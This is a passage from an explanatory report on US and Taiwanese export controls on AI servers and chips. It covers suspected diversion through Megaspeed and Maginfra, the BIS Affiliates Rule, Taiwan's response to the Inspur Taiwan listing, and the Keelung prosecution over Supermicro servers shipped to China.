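The records also show a $445 million agreement between Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for 2,248 computing modules. One of Megaspeed's orders from Aivres was for the same number of H200 servers. The match suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers to provide computing power to Alibaba, though Reuters did not report a link between the two entries. If so, Alibaba would be the Chinese beneficiary, and Inspur would be a supplier earning money from the sale.

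AsiaOne reports that the documents "do not show hardware reaching China". Reuters could not establish which orders were filled, who used all the equipment or whether the companies had obtained any licences they needed. Until November 2026, a shipment of such chips to Malaysia did not need a licence merely because of the destination. It could still need one if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, or if the seller knew the chips would go on to China.

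On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List because of suspected diversion. Stanciuc reports that the Justice Department has also opened a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. BIS blacklisted Apex the same day as Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

### Maginfra and the evidence of arrivals in China

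The *New York Times* findings that came closest to showing restricted equipment entering China were about a different company, Maginfra. According to Liberty Times, this Chinese company imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, and more than 1,500 of them were priced like high-end AI equipment.

Maginfra has no obvious corporate link to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background, its address is near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. The paper also found that Chinese universities, some involved in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to part of a Chinese state-owned bank. William George, head of research at the trade-data company ImportGenius,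 said it was hard not to see signs of a state-backed network for evading export controls.

Import records are much better evidence that goods reached China than the Aivres export figures, because they show a border crossing. They are weaker evidence of what was inside the machines, since a high price suggests advanced chips but does not identify them. Customs records also do not show whether a seller had a licence. A university that sought a server may never have received one.

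Maginfra and Aivres are both connected with servers in Malaysia, but the published accounts do not show that Maginfra imported any machine that Aivres exported. Serial numbers or a chain of invoices could show this. Without them, the findings are consistent with either a single network run for Inspur's benefit or two separate businesses in a region where many companies were trading AI servers.

### The Affiliates Rule

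BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to apply restrictions to unlisted companies based on who owns them, using a 50 per cent ownership test. The test counts both direct stakes and those held through other companies, and BIS adds together the stakes that different listed companies hold in the same business.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 and, shortly before that year ended, announced an extension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. As of early December 2026, a seller dealing with an unlisted subsidiary therefore still faces the same general standard as in 2023.

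Even in force, the rule would not have connected Aivres with Inspur Group. The group reportedly holds about a third of Inspur Electronic, which in turn owns all of Aivres. The group's indirect stake in Aivres is therefore:

1/3 × 100% ≈ 33%

Other listed companies would need to hold roughly another 17 per cent of Inspur Electronic to bring the combined stake to 50 per cent.

Since March 2025, however, Inspur Electronic has itself been on the Entity List. It owns all of Aivres, so Aivres would meet the rule's ownership test as soon as the rule came back into force.

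This might not stop Nvidia from supplying Aivres, because the Entity List's licence requirement does not cover a sale from one Californian company to another. The seller would still be breaking the law if it knew that the chips would be exported illegally. The rule would restrict a foreign subsidiary of Inspur Electronic much more clearly than an American one.

The result for Inspur Taiwan would depend on who owns it. If Inspur Electronic holds at least half of it, the rule would cover it even without its own entry. If Inspur Group directly holds that much, the rule would have covered it through the group's 2023 listing, had the rule existed then. If the shares are spread among companies that are not on the Entity List, only a separate entry would cover it.

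### Naming units or following ownership

Naming companies one by one has advantages. A seller can search for a name in seconds, and the End-User Review Committee has to consider the facts about the companies it lists instead of assuming that every subsidiary behaves like its parent. Individual entries can also cover companies that an ownership test misses, such as Inspur Electronic.

Listing subsidiaries by name is slow. BIS took two years to name the Inspur units, and a group can set up a new subsidiary or rename an old one in weeks. An ownership rule covers a new subsidiary from its first day. In a group with as many layers as Inspur, that could save BIS from finding and listing dozens of units.

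It would also move much of the work to exporters. A distributor who now checks a name would have to find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners and how the stakes add up, sometimes from incomplete or outdated records. The rule would also apply to harmless subsidiaries, and a group could avoid it by selling just over half of a subsidiary to a friendly buyer.

The two methods work better together. After BIS named Inspur Electronic, an ownership rule could have covered the company's foreign subsidiaries without further entries. Maginfra would probably remain outside both the listing and the rule, because having former Inspur employees and a nearby address does not give Inspur an ownership stake. BIS would have to name Maginfra to restrict it through the Entity List.

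## How Taiwan responded

On 26 March 2025, the day after BIS listed Inspur Taiwan, Taiwan's economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, promised to "quickly investigate" the company and find out which US regulations it had allegedly violated. Kuo said the government would impose penalties if the company had acted illegally, according to Liu and Mazzetta's (2025) *Taiwan to probe local unit of China's Inspur added to U.S. blacklist*.

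The ministry does not appear to have published a result. It may have carried out the inquiry and found nothing illegal, dealt with the company privately or passed the matter to another agency. A fine would have had a fair chance of becoming public, since Kuo had told lawmakers about one against another Chinese-backed company a week earlier, but this is a guess from a single example.

### Why a US listing is not an offence in Taiwan

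Kuo's question about US regulations may have no answer, because BIS can list a company without finding that it broke any rule.

The EAR are not part of Taiwan's law, and the listing does not require Inspur Taiwan to close its office or dismiss its engineers. To punish Inspur Taiwan, the government would have to show that the company had broken Taiwan's own rules on exports, Chinese investment or unlicensed Chinese businesses.

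### Export permits

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", which are mostly dual-use goods. The economics ministry checks the purpose and final user of each export, and customs officers stop goods that lack a permit, according to a 2026 summary of closed cases from the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates official failings. Article 27 sets a prison term of up to five years for sending such goods to a restricted area without a permit. Exporting them elsewhere without a permit can lead to fines or the loss of trading rights.

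Mainland China is a restricted area only for 12 categories of chip-making equipment. Integrated circuits are not among them, so the criminal penalty does not apply to chips, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, 公視新聞.

Inspur Taiwan would have needed a permit to send American processors to Jinan in 2024 if the processors were on Taiwan's control list. It could have faced an administrative penalty for shipping them without one, but the export itself would probably not have been a crime. If the processors had stayed in Banqiao while engineers in Jinan used them over the internet, no goods would have left Taiwan.

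### Chinese investment

Chinese investors need the government's approval to invest in Taiwan. Those who invest without it face a fine of NT$120,000 to NT$25 million under Article 93-1 of the act on cross-strait relations. A 2019 amendment raised the maximum from NT$600,000. The authorities can also order the investor to withdraw, suspend its shareholder rights, fine it repeatedly until it complies and, if necessary, have the company's registration revoked. False or incomplete filings carry a fine of up to NT$2.5 million.

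The fine Kuo had described to lawmakers was for breaking the investment rules. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry fined AnyTech, a financial technology firm registered in Singapore but backed by Chinese capital, NT$2.17 million (about $66,000). AnyTech had reportedly set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that worked on a large bank's core credit card system.

For Inspur Taiwan, the issue would be whether its owner declared the Chinese money and obtained approval. Reviewers might not discover this on their own. In a report on the shopping platform Shopee, the Control Yuan found that they rely mainly on shareholding percentages and depend heavily on documents supplied by investors. Names are another difficulty, because Number Media and Digital Cloud, which BIS listed as separate aliases of Inspur Taiwan, may be two translations of one company's name. Taipei Times gave the Chinese name of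 Number Media Ltd. as 數字雲端, which means "digital cloud".

### Unlicensed Chinese offices

The same act bars a mainland company from doing business in Taiwan through a branch or office that the authorities have not approved. Doing so is a crime under Article 93-2. Since 2022 the maximum penalty has been three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million, though courts have imposed much less.

In February 2026, the Taiwan High Court sentenced a man to eight months in prison for his part in a Beijing company's chip-design business. Taiwan did not allow mainland companies to invest in chip design, but according to the judgment, the company's head used a Cayman Islands firm to pose as a foreign investor in 2015 and buy a set-top-box division from the Taiwanese chip designer Sunplus for NT$330 million. In March 2026, the Hsinchu District Court fined a company NT$2 million for the same offence in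 another case.

Between 15 July and 6 August 2025, about four months after Inspur Taiwan's listing, the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau sent more than 300 investigators to 70 locations and summoned 120 people for questioning about 16 Chinese technology companies, according to Taipei Times' *Chinese tech firms probed for illegal operation in Taiwan* (2025). The bureau suspected the companies of posing as foreign or Taiwanese businesses and hiring staff without permission. Huntkey, for example, had allegedly used a Hong Kong identity to recruit engineers who design computer power supplies. The newspaper named five of the 16 companies, and Inspur was not one of them.

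Of the three sets of rules, this one might be the easiest to use against Inspur Taiwan if its office had no licence. Prosecutors would only have to show that the office ran the research centre, without tracing processors or proving that it had a military customer. If the office did have a licence, the case would fail, however much hardware the company had bought for its parent. Neither BIS nor Kuo said whether it had one.

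### Taiwan's own list

In June 2025 the economics ministry added 601 organisations to its strategic high-tech commodities list, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Taipei*. Taiwanese exporters need a permit before sending controlled goods to anyone on the list. Taipei Times reported that the ministry updated the list on its website without announcing the change. The list already included al-Qaeda and the Taliban but had never included a leading Chinese technology company.

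Both accounts mention Huawei and SMIC but not Inspur. The update made 601 additions, so Inspur units may or may not be on the list. TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026) reports that the ministry published another version on 9 June 2026, so an exporter would have to search the current version for each unit's name.

When the ministry listed Huawei, it also listed several of the company's foreign units, including those in Japan, Russia and Germany, which BIS had not done with Inspur in 2023. Listing Inspur Taiwan would have a more limited effect than the US listing, however. Taiwan's list controls exports, so it would not obviously cover a local factory's delivery to Banqiao, whereas the US rules do.

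On 17 June 2025, Beijing objected to Taiwan's decision to add Huawei and SMIC to its entity list. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of politicising technology and trade and said Taiwan's ruling party was "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the U.S.", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Beijing Criticizes Taiwan's Decision to Add Huawei, SMIC to Entity List*. The reported objection did not concern the inquiry into Inspur Taiwan.

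The charge of American influence has some merit. Taiwanese officials have said openly that they are aligning their controls with Washington's, and the Control Yuan warned that Taiwan could face US retaliation if it appeared to be helping China's technology industry. But Taiwan also has its own reason for the controls, since China could use weapons built with such technology against it.

### The gaps the Control Yuan found

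The Control Yuan examined the rules on chip exports in an investigation report dated 21 March 2025, four days before BIS listed the Inspur units. The report was unrelated to Inspur. It followed a 2023 Bloomberg story about four Taiwanese companies that had worked on chip plants in Shenzhen suspected of having links to Huawei.

One of the four was Topco Scientific, then chaired by Kuo, the minister who later promised to investigate Inspur Taiwan. Topco said it had done only environmental engineering for one of the plants, supplied no chipmaking materials or equipment, and taken on the wastewater project before the United States listed the customer.

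The Control Yuan mainly criticized Taiwan for scattering its protections for sensitive technology across the National Security Act, the Trade Secrets Act, investment screening and export controls. It called for regular reviews and more systematic investigation and enforcement. It also found a weakness in Taiwan's control list, which is based on international arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Taiwan is not a member, and the group changes its list only by consensus, which is too slow for technology like AI chips. The Control Yuan suggested following the Netherlands and Japan, which had added controls through their own laws.

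An expert consulted by the Control Yuan said the export rules covered technology connected with goods, but not pure know-how or important data. Inspur Taiwan's engineers could therefore have sent a server design to Jinan without an export permit, unless the design counted as controlled technology or fell under another law. The expert also said that two attempts at a broader law on sensitive technology had failed after industry objected. Companies that relied on the Chinese market opposed controls, while those with Chinese competitors wanted them.

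A second expert warned that Chinese companies could set up research centres in Taiwan to move technology out. The expert was not discussing Inspur, but the warning would fit Inspur Taiwan's R&D centre. The expert recommended checking the government's directory of Chinese-invested businesses against other official records, which would also have been an easy first step in Kuo's inquiry.

The Control Yuan withheld one of its three findings, which asked the economics ministry to make improvements. It closed the case on 8 April 2026 after the government reported back. Some of the improvements in the summary of closed cases predated the report. The ministry cited a database for identifying controlled goods that had been running since February 2024 and briefings for exporters held in 2023 and 2024. It also said it had helped 85 companies set up internal export controls and that investment reviewers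 were doing more to identify companies' ultimate owners.

In the first ten months of 2025, prosecutors charged 70 people in 25 cases under the cross-strait act. The government reported a conviction rate of 100 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for trade secrets cases.

### The Keelung case

In 2026, a criminal case in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, exposed the gap in the Foreign Trade Act. The case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company, with Nvidia chips inside. It is separate from the ministry's inquiry into Inspur Taiwan, and prosecutors have not publicly linked it to Inspur.

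In May, prosecutors alleged that three suspects had used false export declarations to ship dozens of servers to a third country, from which some went on to Hong Kong. Investigators seized 50 servers and more than NT$9 million in cash, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). They made a second round of searches on 29 June and questioned four Supermicro employees, the chief executive of its distributor Albatron and an employee of Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator.

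Supermicro denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office. It said it had been cooperating for months, had given investigators access to the employees' desks and devices, and was not a target of the investigation. But Focus Taiwan listed the office among the places searched. The two accounts may describe the same visit, since investigators can search an employee's desk with the company's consent.

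In July, 中央社's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026) reported that a third round of searches had led to the detention of an Nvidia manager. On 24 August, prosecutors charged nine people, including the manager and two people from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reported eight defendants and an illegal profit of more than NT$600 million.

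By then the case had grown well beyond the 50 servers seized in May. Prosecutors said that 74 had reached China and that another 56 had got no further than Taiwan:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Remained in Taiwan after a failed attempt | 56 |

According to the prosecutors, company staff had to visit any customer that ordered more than eight high-end servers. They alleged that some defendants created fake websites and supplied false information to get past the controls, and that some set up a company in Japan. Prosecutors described the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and asked for the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. No verdict had been reported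 by mid-November.

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raids Supermicro and two supply-chain partners in widening Nvidia smuggling probe* explains that the early charges concerned false documents because exporting AI chips to China without permission was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. When prosecutors sought to detain the Albatron chief executive and two Supermicro employees, they cited suspected forgery and breach of trust. They might have had little to charge an exporter with if its paperwork had been truthful. Any case against Inspur Taiwan over past shipments would likewise require a false declaration or some other offence, as well as proof that the chips had gone to Jinan.

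### Changing the Foreign Trade Act

Pressure to close the gap grew during the investigation. The Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, had held three press conferences about the gap by late June 2026, when the ruling-party legislator Chung Chia-pin joined the group and promised an amendment, according to Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026). Kung Ming-hsin, by then the economics minister, had already said his ministry was working on changes. The changes had to wait for talks with the national security, science and finance authorities, 中央社 reported.

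In October, Kung told Bloomberg that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its export controls, with criminal liability under the Foreign Trade Act for illegal shipments to China. He gave no starting date, according to Liberty Times. Legislators held a public hearing on 2 November. The ministry was still drafting the controls as of 7 December, partly to meet commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026).

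The proposed controls would make cases like Keelung's easier to prosecute, because the export itself could be the crime. They would do less to stop the kind of purchasing that BIS alleged against Inspur's units, because ordinary server processors would probably fall outside controls on advanced chips and a sale within Taiwan is not an export.

American rules were already affecting Taiwanese companies more quickly. By early December the server maker Gigabyte had paused some orders for Southeast Asia while waiting for export licences, according to 商傳媒. The region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of Gigabyte's server business.
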